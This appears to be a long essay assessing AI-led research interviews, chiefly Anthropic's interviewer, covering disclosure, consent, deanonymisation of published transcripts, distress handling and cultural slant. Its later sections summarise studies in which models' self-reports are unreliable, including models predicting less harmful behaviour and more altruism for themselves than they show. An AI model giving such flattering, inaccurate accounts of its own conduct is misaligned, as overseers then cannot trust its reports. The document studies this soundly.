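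Their claim about common ground has been tested only by accident, in the class experiment. The human interviewers were the participants' classmates, who shared their age, their course and probably many of their opinions. Coders didn't rate the answers the classmates got as any better than the AI's. But the interviews were few and about politics, where being a fellow student is not much of an advantage. A fair test would need a subject like debt and interviewers who had been in debt themselves.

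None of these scores can test the critics' claims about understanding and reflexivity.

None of these studies tests Anthropic's tool, and none compares any AI with highly experienced interviewers who met participants face to face. The human "experts" in Geiecke and Jaravel's second test were doctoral students and recent graduates. Claude is almost certainly better than the models that most of these researchers used, but a better model doesn't automatically interview better. Shortly before their German study, Wuttke and colleagues tried switching from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5, but GPT-5 strayed off topic and asked too many follow-up questions. They went back to GPT-4o, the model they had written their instructions for.

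Sociologists could easily do part of the missing test by grading a sample of Anthropic's 1,250 published transcripts, as they did with Geiecke and Jaravel's. Learning what a skilled interviewer would have heard from the same kinds of people would require new interviews.

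## What people tell an AI interviewer, and how it is protected

A student can describe in detail how a tutor helped her with an essay but leave out that she cried in his office. Coders would give her a high score for specificity because they can only score what she typed. How much people hold back is separate from how well an interviewer asks questions, and the two sides of the dispute have opposite expectations about it.

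### Two reasons to open up

Cotter and colleagues expect people to say more to someone who shares their experience. An interviewer who has dealt with debt collectors already knows the humiliation, and a participant has some reason to trust her to take the story the right way. They think that even being "a fellow human" with first-hand emotions helps, so in their view any human interviewer starts with an advantage over Claude.

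Defenders of AI interviewers think people hold back mostly because they fear being judged. A chatbot has no opinion of the participant for her to worry about. Geiecke and Jaravel suggest that this matters most in polarised elections, when some voters may prefer to explain themselves to an AI.

The two explanations overlap. Someone who grew up poor is easy to talk to about debt partly because she is unlikely to look down on anyone for having it. If that is most of the reason, a machine can have the same effect in a different way. But a machine can't offer the recognition that comes from having had the same experience. So an AI interviewer would probably do well when shame keeps people from talking, and badly when they doubt that they will be understood. A teacher who lets AI write all her comments on essays might admit it more readily to a chatbot than to another teacher, but prefer the other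 teacher if she wanted to talk about why it bothers her.

A paper form offers the same freedom from judgment, so this advantage isn't unique to AI. The conversation is also less private than it seems, since researchers may read the transcript later. A participant who remembers this may be as guarded with Claude as with anyone.

Andrew Gillen, who teaches engineering at Northeastern University, expects people to respond differently to a bot because it has nothing at stake and can't understand why it is asking. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI bots could be a new tool*, he recalls applying for a job at a college that had him record video answers to set questions. It was technically the same as answering on a video call, he says, "and yet it felt so much worse". But nothing responded to his answers, so his experience is better evidence of what it's like to record answers alone than of what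 it's like to talk to a chatbot.

People can talk freely to an AI interviewer without telling the truth. *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) reports on a study which found that AI job interviews changed how candidates behaved, and that the AI could not tell when they exaggerated. People have less reason to exaggerate in a research interview, though someone who wants to look competent still might.

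### Ratings and preferences

After testing the interviewer on 1,250 professionals, Anthropic asked them three questions about the experience. In their answers, 97.6% rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, 96.96% gave a rating in the same range for how well the conversation had captured their thoughts, and 99.12% said they would recommend the format to others.

The 99% approval came from crowdworkers who had volunteered for a paid task and had just finished it. Anyone who disliked the idea of talking to an AI could have picked a different task. Anthropic had no comparison group interviewed by people, and human interviewers might also have received 99% approval.

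More importantly, none of the three questions asked whether people had held anything back. Someone who didn't mention using AI against her employer's rules could truthfully report a pleasant conversation, and leaving it out may have made the conversation more pleasant. The question about capturing her thoughts comes closest, but she could easily take it to mean the thoughts she had chosen to share.

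An experiment from Ohio State University and the University of Houston gives an idea of how little such ratings move. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, paid 2,243 Americans a flat $3 to give their views on immigration and tariffs. People who only ticked boxes typically took under seven minutes, while those who talked to an AI first and then ticked the boxes took more than 14, which cut their hourly pay by about half. Yet people who had talked to the AI were only 0.06 of a point less satisfied on a seven-point scale, and even that could be chance. Perhaps they enjoyed the conversation, since some participants called ordinary surveys "bubble hell". Or perhaps regular survey-takers are used to uneven pay. Either way, a rating that hardly changes when the work doubles is unlikely to register that someone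 left out an awkward fact. (Barari and colleagues did find that their chatbot's follow-ups made the experience slightly worse.)

Geiecke and Jaravel asked participants whether they would rather have their next interview with an AI or with a person. About half chose the AI, 15% chose a person and 35% didn't mind, according to Fast Company Middle East. Jaravel told the magazine's source, the education news site EdSurge, that people saw the AI as "a non-judgmental entity". In their paper, he and Geiecke more cautiously describe this as a recurring theme for some of the people who preferred the AI.

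These participants came from Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay, and they knew in advance that a chatbot would interview them, so those most put off by the idea may never have started. The rest compared an interview they had just had with one they had to imagine. Participants in the experiment by Cuevas and colleagues made the same kind of comparison but preferred a human, so the preference isn't consistent across studies.

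Feeling free to speak might also make no difference to what people say. A week before the French legislative election of 2024, Geiecke and Jaravel used their AI to interview 422 voters. Among far-right voters, 77% gave immigration as a key reason for their choice, 47% gave insecurity and crime, and 30% gave policies that favour French citizens over foreigners. Someone might soften that last view for a professor. But no person interviewed a similar group of voters, so it is impossible to say whether fewer of them would have expressed it to a human interviewer.

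A proper test would need people whose secrets the researchers could check. Researchers could recruit clients of a debt advice service who agree to share its records of what they owe. They could randomly assign each person to an interviewer who has been in debt, an interviewer who hasn't, or an AI, and compare what people disclose with the records. The critics should expect people to disclose most fully to the interviewer who has been in debt, and the defenders should expect them to disclose most fully to the AI. None of the studies described so far did this. The Copenhagen experiment came closest, but it was about asking for help with university work, which is only mildly embarrassing.

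### Skipped questions

The Copenhagen experiment's one finding about what people hold back was that only students interviewed by the AI used the skip button. All 41 students had this button in their chat window and could use it to skip a question. Five of the 20 who talked to the AI used it, 22 times in total, and none of the 21 who talked to a person did. If the interviewer made no difference, a gap this large would turn up in only about two experiments out of 100. The result is suggestive, but with so few students and so many other comparisons, it could be a fluke.

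Guven and colleagues see the skipped questions as the clearest way the AI did worse, and offer three explanations. Refusing to answer may be less awkward when the interviewer is a machine. Students may have treated the AI's interview more like a survey, where leaving a question blank is normal. Or they may have grown tired of the follow-ups, since the AI often asked as many as it could. Only five students skipped questions, too few to show which explanation is right.

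If the first explanation is right, students who don't feel judged by a machine find it easier both to confess things to it and to decline to answer. The researcher loses some data when a student declines, but the student gains some control over her privacy, and a student facing a person may have answered only out of politeness. If students were instead tired of follow-ups, the AI should ask fewer. The researchers could partly answer this by checking their transcripts to see whether students skipped the more personal questions or the last in a long series of follow-ups.

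People can also decline before an interview begins. OpenResearch, which studies what happens when people receive unconditional cash, offered participants a chatbot in two of its surveys. OpenResearch's *Can AI Help Surveys Keep Up with How People Work Today?* (2026) reports that about 79% accepted for a survey about stress, but only 65.8% of 2,120 people did for a later one about employment. The team thinks work may be a less engaging subject, and that some people had tried the chatbot before and didn't want to repeat it. It also suspects that some were worried about privacy or had come to think worse of AI. If so, the conversations came disproportionately from people with the fewest such concerns, and their openness is a poor guide to how the others would have behaved.

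Those who accepted told the chatbot about losing jobs, facing discrimination and being unable to afford food. One described training for two under-the-table jobs and never getting paid. Several people first reported a single job and mentioned other income only after follow-up questions. Someone who styles her relatives' hair, and charges them when they have the money, may not think of it as a job, so shame probably had little to do with the omission. Any patient interviewer could find this out, even one people wouldn't trust with secrets.

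In OpenResearch's survey about stress, the chatbot could briefly acknowledge people's feelings, which improved the experience for many, but about 21% found it at least somewhat "creepy". This fits the critics' warning that people may find an AI with a human manner alienating. It also suggests that a chatbot can lose the advantage of not being a person if it acts too much like one.

### Opinions that move during the interview

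An interview can change the opinion it is meant to record. Austin and colleagues asked one group whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay in the United States legally, on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". An AI then asked them to explain their answers. After some questions about personality and politics, they answered the same question again. A second group got one fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?", instead of the AI, and a third group didn't have to explain anything. The procedure for tariffs was the same.

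The AI got richer explanations than the fixed question did, with about 0.75 more reasons per person on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. But people who explained their views to the AI also moved slightly towards the extremes. They ended up further from the middle of the scale than the group that explained nothing, by 0.064 of a point on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs. The immigration difference is about what would result if six people in every 100 moved one step outwards and nobody else moved.

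Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) presents this as a caution about AI interviews. But the AI may not be the cause. People who answered the single fixed question moved nearly as much on immigration, by 0.057, although that figure could be due to chance. Putting reasons into words may be enough to harden an opinion. On immigration, however, the AI raised the share of people who changed their answer in either direction by 13 percentage points, compared with 6 for the fixed question.

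A further group, who talked to the AI before seeing the tick-box question, were 0.35 of a point more favourable to letting immigrants stay than the others. This effect is larger but has had less attention. There was no such difference on tariffs. Since no human interviewers took part, the experiment can't show whether a person would have had the same influence, but Holstein and Gubrium would expect any interviewer to have some. Austin and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether people's "true" answer is the quick one or the one they give after thinking aloud.

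Someone who agrees to describe her opinion hasn't necessarily agreed to have it changed. The average shifts in this experiment were small, but Anthropic had 80,508 people explain their hopes for AI to its own AI product. It would be easy to warn participants that discussing a subject can affect what they think about it.

### What Anthropic tells participants

Anthropic says it tells participants how it plans to use their responses before they agree to an interview. The terms have differed between studies. The crowdworkers in the first test agreed to the most exposure by consenting to the public release of their transcripts.

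People in the public study agreed to less. Before they chose to take part, Anthropic told them that it would use their responses for research and might publish them with personally identifying information removed. It removed details that could identify a particular person before a small team of researchers analysed the responses, and staff checked each quotation again before publication. For example, a doctor in Israel described how AI helped with a painful condition that local neurologists couldn't explain, and the published version has "severe neurological disorder" in brackets in place of the diagnosis.

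Anthropic says in its privacy notice for these interviews that it stores them for up to five years and uses them for research and to improve its models. Reviewers see the responses without the participant's email address. If a participant had turned on Memory, which lets Claude draw on past conversations, Claude could do so during the interview but would not add the interview to its memory. Claude may therefore have already had a good deal of information about some participants. Anthropic didn't mention Memory in an earlier version of the notice.

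The terms for interviews since 23 March 2026 are broader. Anthropic may combine a person's answers with summaries of how they use Claude, and may analyse their answers to several studies together to see how their views change. In a supplementary policy, Anthropic lists model training among the possible uses. Where it has asked for consent, it gives that as one legal basis for training. It also relies on scientific research and on its "legitimate interests", a basis in European data protection law that doesn't require consent.

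None of this is unusual for a technology company. But Anthropic classified the December responses as customer feedback, and a research participant who has just described her mother's death may not think of herself as a customer. De-identification also protects her only if nobody can identify her from the story itself.

### Identifying people in the released transcripts

Anonymity can be hard to guarantee, as the transcripts from the first test show. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, examined the interviews with 125 scientists, from which Anthropic had removed some details. She found 24 interviews that mentioned published work and, using widely available AI tools, linked six of them to specific publications. Some of these were theses or dissertations, which have a single author and therefore identified the participant.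 The others narrowed the possibilities to a few co-authors.

Six is a quarter of the 24 interviews but only about 5% of the scientists. The number could grow because some scientists described work they had not yet published, and future AI tools will probably be better at making such connections.

The scientists had reasons to want privacy. Some admitted to Claude that they lacked confidence in their technical skills, and some implied criticism of their colleagues. Others described uses of AI that might break a journal's or an employer's rules. If people say such things to a machine because it won't judge them, publishing the transcript exposes them to judgment by other people. Participants who speak more candidly have more to lose if someone recognises them.

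Li also found that Claude's follow-up questions contributed to the problem. In several cases the scientist's first answer revealed little, but later answers added more detail as Claude kept asking. People "may not fully realize what they have shared" when they share it gradually, she says in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026). A good human interviewer draws people out in the same way. The follow-up questions that Anthropic values most are therefore also a privacy risk, which grows as the interviewer gets better.

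Li wrote to Anthropic the day after it released the transcripts. She suggested that it take them down, at least temporarily, explain the risk to participants, and ask for their consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It amended the dataset's description to clarify what people had consented to, but had taken no further action as of 8 January 2026. A spokesperson later told Northeastern University that Anthropic follows "rigorous de-identification protocols" in research where people expect anonymity.

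Anthropic's reply settles whether it had permission to publish, but leaves open whether participants understood what they were permitting. Li notes that Claude assured people in the general group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. This was literally true of the release, because Anthropic attached no names, but a participant could reasonably have taken it to mean that nobody would find out who had said what.

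The advice to leave out identifying information is harder to defend in the scientists' case. Claude opened their interviews by asking them to describe a recent research project, from the first idea to the final result. An honest answer comes close to identifying the scientist. Participants could have protected themselves only by answering vaguely, which would have defeated the purpose of the interview. Anthropic could have avoided this conflict by asking scientists how they use AI in general, or by letting participants read their transcripts and remove details before release.

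Guven and colleagues dealt with the problem by keeping their transcripts private. They had promised the students confidentiality, so they published the interview guide, the AI's instructions and the coders' scores, but no answers. They also withheld each student's age, gender and course, because in a group of 41 that combination could nearly identify someone. As a result, outsiders can't read the interviews and judge the AI's questions for themselves, though they can with Anthropic's 1,250. Researchers will have to give up either some outside checking of their work or some protection for participants. Sharing transcripts only with researchers who sign an agreement is one compromise, and Anthropic's newer terms would allow something like it.

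### Running the model locally

Guven and colleagues ran the Copenhagen experiment's model on their own computers, partly to keep the interviews away from AI companies. They argue that locally hosted models should be the default in social science wherever they perform well enough.

Their first reason is confidentiality. Interviewers usually promise that only the research team will see what people say, but a university that uses a commercial model normally has to send every answer to the company that runs it. The second reason is legal. Under the European Union's data protection law, a university that sends personal data to a company needs a formal agreement on how the company will handle it, and the researchers say that large providers' compliance is hard to guarantee. The third reason is scientific. A company can withdraw its model or change it without notice, so people interviewed in June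 could get a slightly different interviewer from people interviewed in May. A downloaded model stays the same for as long as the researchers keep the file.

Local hosting protects participants from one particular risk. It would not have helped the six scientists, because the danger to them came from publication, and it doesn't prevent a careless researcher from losing a laptop. A downloaded model can also be as opaque as a commercial one. For example, the company behind the Copenhagen model hasn't documented its training data.

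Anthropic already runs its interviewer on a model it controls, so in a sense it does what the Copenhagen researchers recommend. But a university that hosts its own chatbot can interview students about their use of AI without any AI company hearing the answers. Claude users who talk to Anthropic Interviewer are giving their opinions, many of them about Anthropic, to the company that made the interviewer, runs the study and holds their past conversations. Some people might be less frank about a product when its maker is listening, even if Anthropic hosts the interviewer in its own data centres.

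OpenResearch used a commercial OpenAI model but sent it no names or study numbers. OpenResearch says OpenAI neither keeps the conversations nor trains on them. A participant could still reveal who she is by typing her employer's name and the street where she lives.

### When a participant is distressed

Cotter and colleagues argue that empathy helps keep research ethical because it guides interviewers in respecting people's boundaries. One of OpenResearch's conversations may illustrate their point. A food delivery driver who also cares for a relative told the chatbot about feeling "an overwhelming sense of dread" when there was no money for bills or food. The chatbot replied that the financial strain seemed to add significant pressure, then asked how secure the work was as a source of income.

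The chatbot's reply was polite and its question was relevant, but it treated the driver's dread as information about the job. Many people would have stopped to ask whether the driver had enough to eat that week, and a well-prepared interviewer would have had a food bank's number ready. The driver went on answering questions, so perhaps no harm came of it.

If a participant mentions self-harm, Gårdhus and colleagues think the remark should go to a professional. They plan to add a component that flags dangerous moments, but the current version of their platform can't do this, and they say it is unsuitable for sensitive interviews with vulnerable people. They also say that most earlier AI interviewers, including those of Geiecke and Jaravel and of Wuttke and colleagues, had no explicit safeguards of this kind.

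Anthropic is in a somewhat different position, because it trains Claude to handle emotional conversations with ordinary users. It also says its Trust and Safety team may review an interview flagged for breaking the usage policy. But grieving doesn't break the policy, and Anthropic's published terms for participants don't describe a way to refer an interview to a person because the participant needs help.

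The number of people involved makes this more serious. A soldier in Ukraine told Claude about moments "when death breathed in my face", and an American healthcare worker wrote from a homeless shelter. Anthropic held roughly 11,500 interviews a day that week, too many for any team to watch, but an automatic check could have picked out conversations for trained staff to review. If one participant in 1,000 showed signs of serious distress, staff would have had about 80 conversations to review over the week, which is manageable even in different languages. The check would miss some people and raise false alarms about others, but a human interviewer working alone also misses things.

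Stated boundaries are easier for a program to respect. The Copenhagen platform checks before each follow-up whether the participant has refused to answer, and if so it moves on. OpenResearch's participants could type "SKIP" to pass over a question or "STOP" to leave the conversation. These rules don't require empathy, but they fail when someone doesn't want to continue and doesn't say so, because she is embarrassed or hasn't realised it herself. The best part of the critics' case is that an empathetic interviewer might notice this reluctance, especially in the same room.

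Empathy has its own dangers, however. Gazso and Bischoping understood their participants and pressed them anyway. A warm interviewer can also make people forget that they are talking to a researcher and reveal more than they meant to. Empathy helps an interviewer notice trouble, but participants also need clear consent, an easy way to stop, and somebody with the duty and the means to act. A human interviewer working alone can be that person, but a team that uses an AI interviewer has to arrange for someone in advance.

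Safeguards meant to protect participants can also cut them off. OpenResearch found that participants describing hard times may use blunt or emotional language, which automatic filters can misread. If a filter ends the conversation because a man swears about an employer who cheated him, he may conclude that the researchers didn't want to hear about it. OpenResearch says it still has no systematic way to tell whether such filters are too strict or too loose.

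## Whether a model can have a standpoint or examine itself

A filter that cuts people off for swearing will consistently treat blunt people worse than polite ones, even though it has no upbringing or opinion of them.

In the Penn State article, Cotter and colleagues deny that Anthropic's tool has a position but also warn that it can carry the worldviews of its training data and its makers. Both claims can be true, because a "position" can mean a life history or a systematic slant. The filter has a slant but no life history, and the same may be true of Claude.

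An interviewer can be slanted without asking leading questions. Suppose the schoolteacher says that her mother wants her to give up teaching and help run the family shop. Claude could ask what she wants for herself, or how the family would manage if she refused. Either is a good follow-up. But if Claude nearly always asked people what they wanted for themselves, participants would look more individualistic in the transcripts than they are, and a reader couldn't detect the slant from any single transcript.

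### Measurements of slant

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) looked for this kind of slant in the advice that models give. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each responded to ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or challenge a manager. The dilemmas came in versions for ten countries. Some versions were in English and some in the local language, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (family and community come first) to 5 (the individual comes first). Jeripity Venkata then compared the scores with how people in each country had answered the World Values Survey.

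On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan it was −0.43, so the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than Japanese people report being. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to old stereotypes in the training text. The models were also slightly more deferential than survey respondents on whether to challenge a manager, so they don't lean the same way on every topic.

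I wouldn't put much weight on the size of these gaps.

A country's average answer to a survey question about divorce isn't on the same scale as a score for advice about arranged marriage, even if both run from 1 to 5. The comparison between models is more reliable, because all three were given the same dilemmas and scored by the same judges. Claude's gap was 0.89, GPT-5.4's was 0.92 and Gemini's was 0.46. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Anthropic made Claude more individualist by training it on principles such as personal autonomy. But the gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was nearly the same, which points to something the two companies share, such as the text they train on.

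Earlier measurements mostly agree. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison in which the values of five GPT models most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. On politics, *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 comparison with American opinion polls, in which models that companies had tuned with human feedback leaned towards the opinions of liberal, well-off and well-educated Americans. Those models are now long out of date.

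None of these researchers had a model conduct an interview. A model that leans one way when giving advice may lean less when instructed to encourage people to share their views. Researchers would have to examine its follow-up questions to find out.

### How human interviewers affect answers

Human interviewers also affect the answers people give, even when they read out identical questions. In *The effect of interviewer gender on the survey response*, Huddy, Billig and colleagues randomly assigned male and female interviewers to participants in two local surveys. On questions about women's issues and equality, participants gave slightly but consistently more feminist answers to female interviewers. Pew Research Center (2017) notes that both Black and white Americans tend to express more favourable attitudes towards Black people when the interviewer is Black.

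These effects depend on whom participants think they are talking to, and participants are often wrong about this on the telephone. Pew found that 20% of white participants with a white interviewer misjudged the interviewer's race, and another 12% didn't guess.

An interviewer's race or gender matters largely because participants adjust their answers to suit the person they imagine, whereas a model's slant would affect answers through the questions it asks. Claude could affect answers in both ways. It has no race or gender, but it is an AI asking people about AI. Just as some people express more feminist views to a female interviewer, some might well express more enthusiasm about AI to Claude.

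Participants are unlikely to notice a slant in the questions. Wuttke and colleagues report that people in the German study of migration rated the AI interviewer above the middle of the scale for impartiality. Some participants in *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling* (2026) thought an AI suited subjects such as racism because it was neutral and wouldn't judge them. Although participants can tell whether an interviewer seems to disapprove of them, they can't tell which of their remarks another interviewer would have followed up.

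The critics' remedy is an interviewer who has something in common with the participant, as in their example about debt. The 2010 review *Interviewer effects in public health surveys* found little evidence on whether matching interviewers to participants makes answers more valid. Participants may tell a similar interviewer more, but they may also say what they think that interviewer wants to hear.

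### One interviewer in every conversation

Human interviewers on a team have different biases, and some of these cancel out. For example, one interviewer may dwell on family and another on money. Claude brings the same tendencies to every conversation, although its exact words vary.

*The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for how much interviewers multiply the variance of a survey average: 1 + (b − 1) × IIC. Here b is the number of interviews per interviewer, and IIC, the intra-interviewer correlation, measures how similar the answers collected by the same interviewer are. The median IIC is usually below 0.02. But if each interviewer does 50 interviews, even an IIC of 0.02 almost doubles the variance (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98), which increases the margin of error by about 40%.

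For a single interviewer with 80,508 interviews and an IIC of 0.02, the formula gives a factor of about 1,600, and dividing 80,508 by that factor leaves about 50. So if Claude were a typical draw from all the interviewers Anthropic might have used, its interviews would estimate an average about as precisely as 50 interviews by 50 different people. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how strongly Claude affects answers, and the effect may be much smaller on many questions. But extra interviews by the same model reduce only the uncertainty that comes from differences between participants, not the interviewer's own effect, and researchers can't see how large that effect is without a second interviewer for comparison.

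Human teams can have this problem too. Olson and colleagues point out that fixed characteristics of interviewers typically bias the results, and if a professor hires only young sociology graduates, their shared outlook won't average out. A single interviewer also has an advantage, because if Claude nudges everyone equally, the nudge disappears when researchers compare groups. But a cultural slant probably doesn't affect everyone equally. If Claude's questions suit Germans better than Nigerians, some of the difference between their answers will come from Claude.

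An unannounced model update can change how an AI interviewer behaves partway through a study, which is one reason Guven and colleagues prefer a model they host themselves. Anthropic controls its own model and collected the public interviews in a week, so the risk for those interviews was probably small. The risk is larger for the monthly survey on AI and work. If people sound more worried in March than in February, they may be more worried, or a newer Claude may ask about worries more often. Jeripity Venkata dealt with this by recording the exact version of each model. Anthropic says in its December 2025 post that Claude powers the interviewer, but doesn't give the version.

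### What a model can report about itself

The critics also write that the tool has no "capacity for self-reflection". They could mean that it can't revise a question mid-conversation, that it can't report accurately on its own internal states, or that it can't take responsibility for how its background shapes a study.

Claude can revise a question, as it did when the austegard.com interviewee didn't answer one about his fears. It only had to read the conversation to do that, but a human interviewer would have relied on much the same information.

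Whether a model can report on its internal states is harder to test, because its training data includes many descriptions of human introspection that it can imitate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic avoided this problem in experiments it first reported in 2025. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that went with a word such as "bread", then added that pattern to Claude's activations during an unrelated conversation. He told Claude that researchers might inject a "thought" this way and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported the injection before using the word itself and also named the concept.

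Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best settings, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". Anthropic's production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so Claude wasn't just guessing. When Claude had no warning and was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it gave answers suggestive of introspection in 2 of 50 trials. An interviewer's situation is closer to this one, since nobody warns her which of her assumptions is about to affect her next question.

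Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on models whose inner workings are open to inspection. At the best settings, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, again without false alarms. They were much worse at naming the concept, with peaks of 13.9% and 12.9%. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is odd but can't reliably identify it. An interviewer with only that ability might sense that something was affecting her questions but blame the wrong thing.

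Training also affects what a model reports about itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up whose authors include Anthropic researchers, reports that suppressing the internal pattern behind refusals in Google's Gemma 3 raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The researchers think training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which hides some of what they can detect. If so, a model's denial that it has a slant may reflect its training more than whether it has one.

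*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes the sharpest criticism. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed a version of Anthropic's test often reported these prompts as injections. The models still couldn't tell the two apart when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer. They may have detected only that something was unusual, without any special view of their own workings. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude model that Lindsey used, and they conclude that there isn't enough evidence for introspection, not that models lack it.

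A high score on an introspection test can be weak evidence of introspection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which one. OLMo 3, an open model, was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But early in training, when the model was still guessing, a simple statistical classifier could already find the altered sentence from the activations with 98.3% accuracy. Since such a simple method could find the answer, the task didn't require broad access to the model's own computation.

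For an interviewer, the more useful question is whether a model can predict its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured models from six companies on nine sets of tests, including some for demographic bias, and asked the models to predict their own results. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But it was 0.28 when the same models made predictions about "capable AI agents in general", so they seemed to be drawing on general knowledge about AI. Recent large models, including Claude Sonnet 5, showed no more self-knowledge than small ones.

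On one of the tests for demographic bias, the models' unaided predictions had a slightly negative correlation (−0.11) with their actual behaviour, although that behaviour varied considerably between models. The models also predicted less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) reports similar overestimates across 24 models, which on average rated themselves 77.5% altruistic but behaved altruistically 65.6% of the time. Asking Claude would therefore be a poor way to find out how its outlook had shaped the 80,508 interviews.

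### Who answers for the study

People are not very good at introspection either. Singh and colleagues cite many psychological studies in which people invented explanations for their own behaviour. If reflexivity required accurate introspection, many human researchers would not be capable of it.

The critics' example doesn't require much introspection. When they consider what students might hold back from a professor, they start from the fact that they are professors and reason about how students treat professors. Claude could similarly write that it is Anthropic's product and that participants may therefore be less critical of it, which would be worth telling readers.

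The professors can also act on their conclusions. They can send someone else to do the next interviews, drop a finding they no longer trust, and reply to a reader who thinks they have fooled themselves. If that reader is right, the professors' reputations suffer. Claude had no such authority over Anthropic's studies and nothing to lose if the studies were wrong.

Even if a future model could introspect well enough to report accurately that a participant's remark about family duty had affected its next question less than her remark about ambition, somebody would still have to decide whether this mattered, whether to repeat the interviews and what to tell readers. The report also might not reveal much of a slant, because a slant is a pattern across many conversations. A researcher would have to compare transcripts to learn whether Claude asks women about their families more often than it asks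 men.

### Substitutes for a reflexive interviewer

If Anthropic publishes prompts and transcripts, outsiders can make that comparison themselves. In one respect this is better than a reflexive statement, which readers mostly have to take on trust. Anthropic has released the test transcripts and research goals but not the system prompts. Most of the test participants were in Western countries, so their interviews are a poor place to look for a Western slant. The transcripts from the public study would be better for this, but Anthropic hasn't released them. It has good reason to protect the participants, though it could, without identifying anyone, publish how often Claude followed up on family, money or religion in each country.

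Running the same study with different models would reveal any slant that the models don't share. Anthropic used only Claude, but it could have given a few thousand randomly chosen participants a different interviewer. But agreement between the models wouldn't show that either was neutral, since Claude and GPT-5.4 leaned almost equally far in Jeripity Venkata's test. Disagreement could also come from the instructions, since *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling* warns that prompts written for one model may fail with another. Wuttke and colleagues had this problem when they tried GPT-5. Assigning some participants at random to human interviewers would be a better check, because people are less likely to share whatever slant the models have in common.

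The human team can also write the reflexive statement. Anthropic admits that its own perspectives shaped the analysis, but that would be true of any interview study, so it doesn't help a reader judge this one. A more useful statement would discuss what it means for a company to interview its own customers about its own kind of product, what the team expected to hear, and which findings would have been unwelcome. Anthropic has been open about wanting product feedback, and it names the people who led the project, analysed the data and worked on the method, so readers know whom to ask about the other points.

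## What the analysis of 81,000 interviews can show

Claude did most of the reading in the public study, so what anyone can learn about the 80,508 participants depends on how well Claude categorized their conversations.

Anthropic first ran a clustering program, which groups similar answers without a preset list of topics, and based its categories on the groups. *Compacting*, a Substack essay about the study, quotes Anthropic's appendix on this step. Claude then read each transcript and assigned the person's main hope to just one of nine categories. It could label several concerns per person, and the average was 2.3. It also rated each person's overall feeling about AI from 1 to 7, and Anthropic counted 5 or more as positive.

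Claude also picked the quotations. Staff checked them for identifying details before publication, but that check wouldn't catch a genuine but atypical quotation.

### An answer that starts with email

In another invented exchange, Claude asks the schoolteacher what AI would do for her if she could wave a magic wand. She says it would answer the emails parents send her in the evening. Claude asks what that would make possible. "I could have dinner with my daughter without my phone on the table," she types, "though I'd hate the parents to find out it wasn't me."

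Anthropic's category "professional excellence" covers people who want AI to take over routine tasks so they can do better work. "Life management" covers relief from mental burden, and "time freedom" covers getting time back from work for family, hobbies or rest. Claude would probably, and reasonably, choose time freedom for the teacher. But that label leaves out that she mentioned her daughter only after a follow-up, and that she seems to want to pay attention at dinner more than she wants a longer evening. It also leaves out her embarrassment, which doesn't fit well into any of Anthropic's main categories of concern.

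An interpretive researcher might start with the teacher's embarrassment. A father had thanked the teacher for a remark the software wrote, and the researcher might wonder whether the teacher feels she owes people her attention and is giving some of them a substitute. That idea could be wrong, but the researcher could look for it in other interviews. Nobody could form this idea from a spreadsheet that lists the teacher under "time freedom".

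Real interviews can be just as hard to classify. One participant published a conversation as *Interview with Claude* (2025). It covers the erosion of craft, ADHD, mental load and whose work is treated as important, but Claude still had to choose one main hope for that person.

The one-label rule also affects the ranking. If Claude had been allowed to record several hopes per person, as it did with concerns, more people would have counted as wanting free time, and professional excellence might not have come first.

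### How accurate the labels are

*Compacting* reports that Anthropic's appendix describes the classifiers as "hand-validated", so people checked at least some of Claude's labels. How reassuring this is depends on how often they agreed with Claude, for which labels and in which languages.

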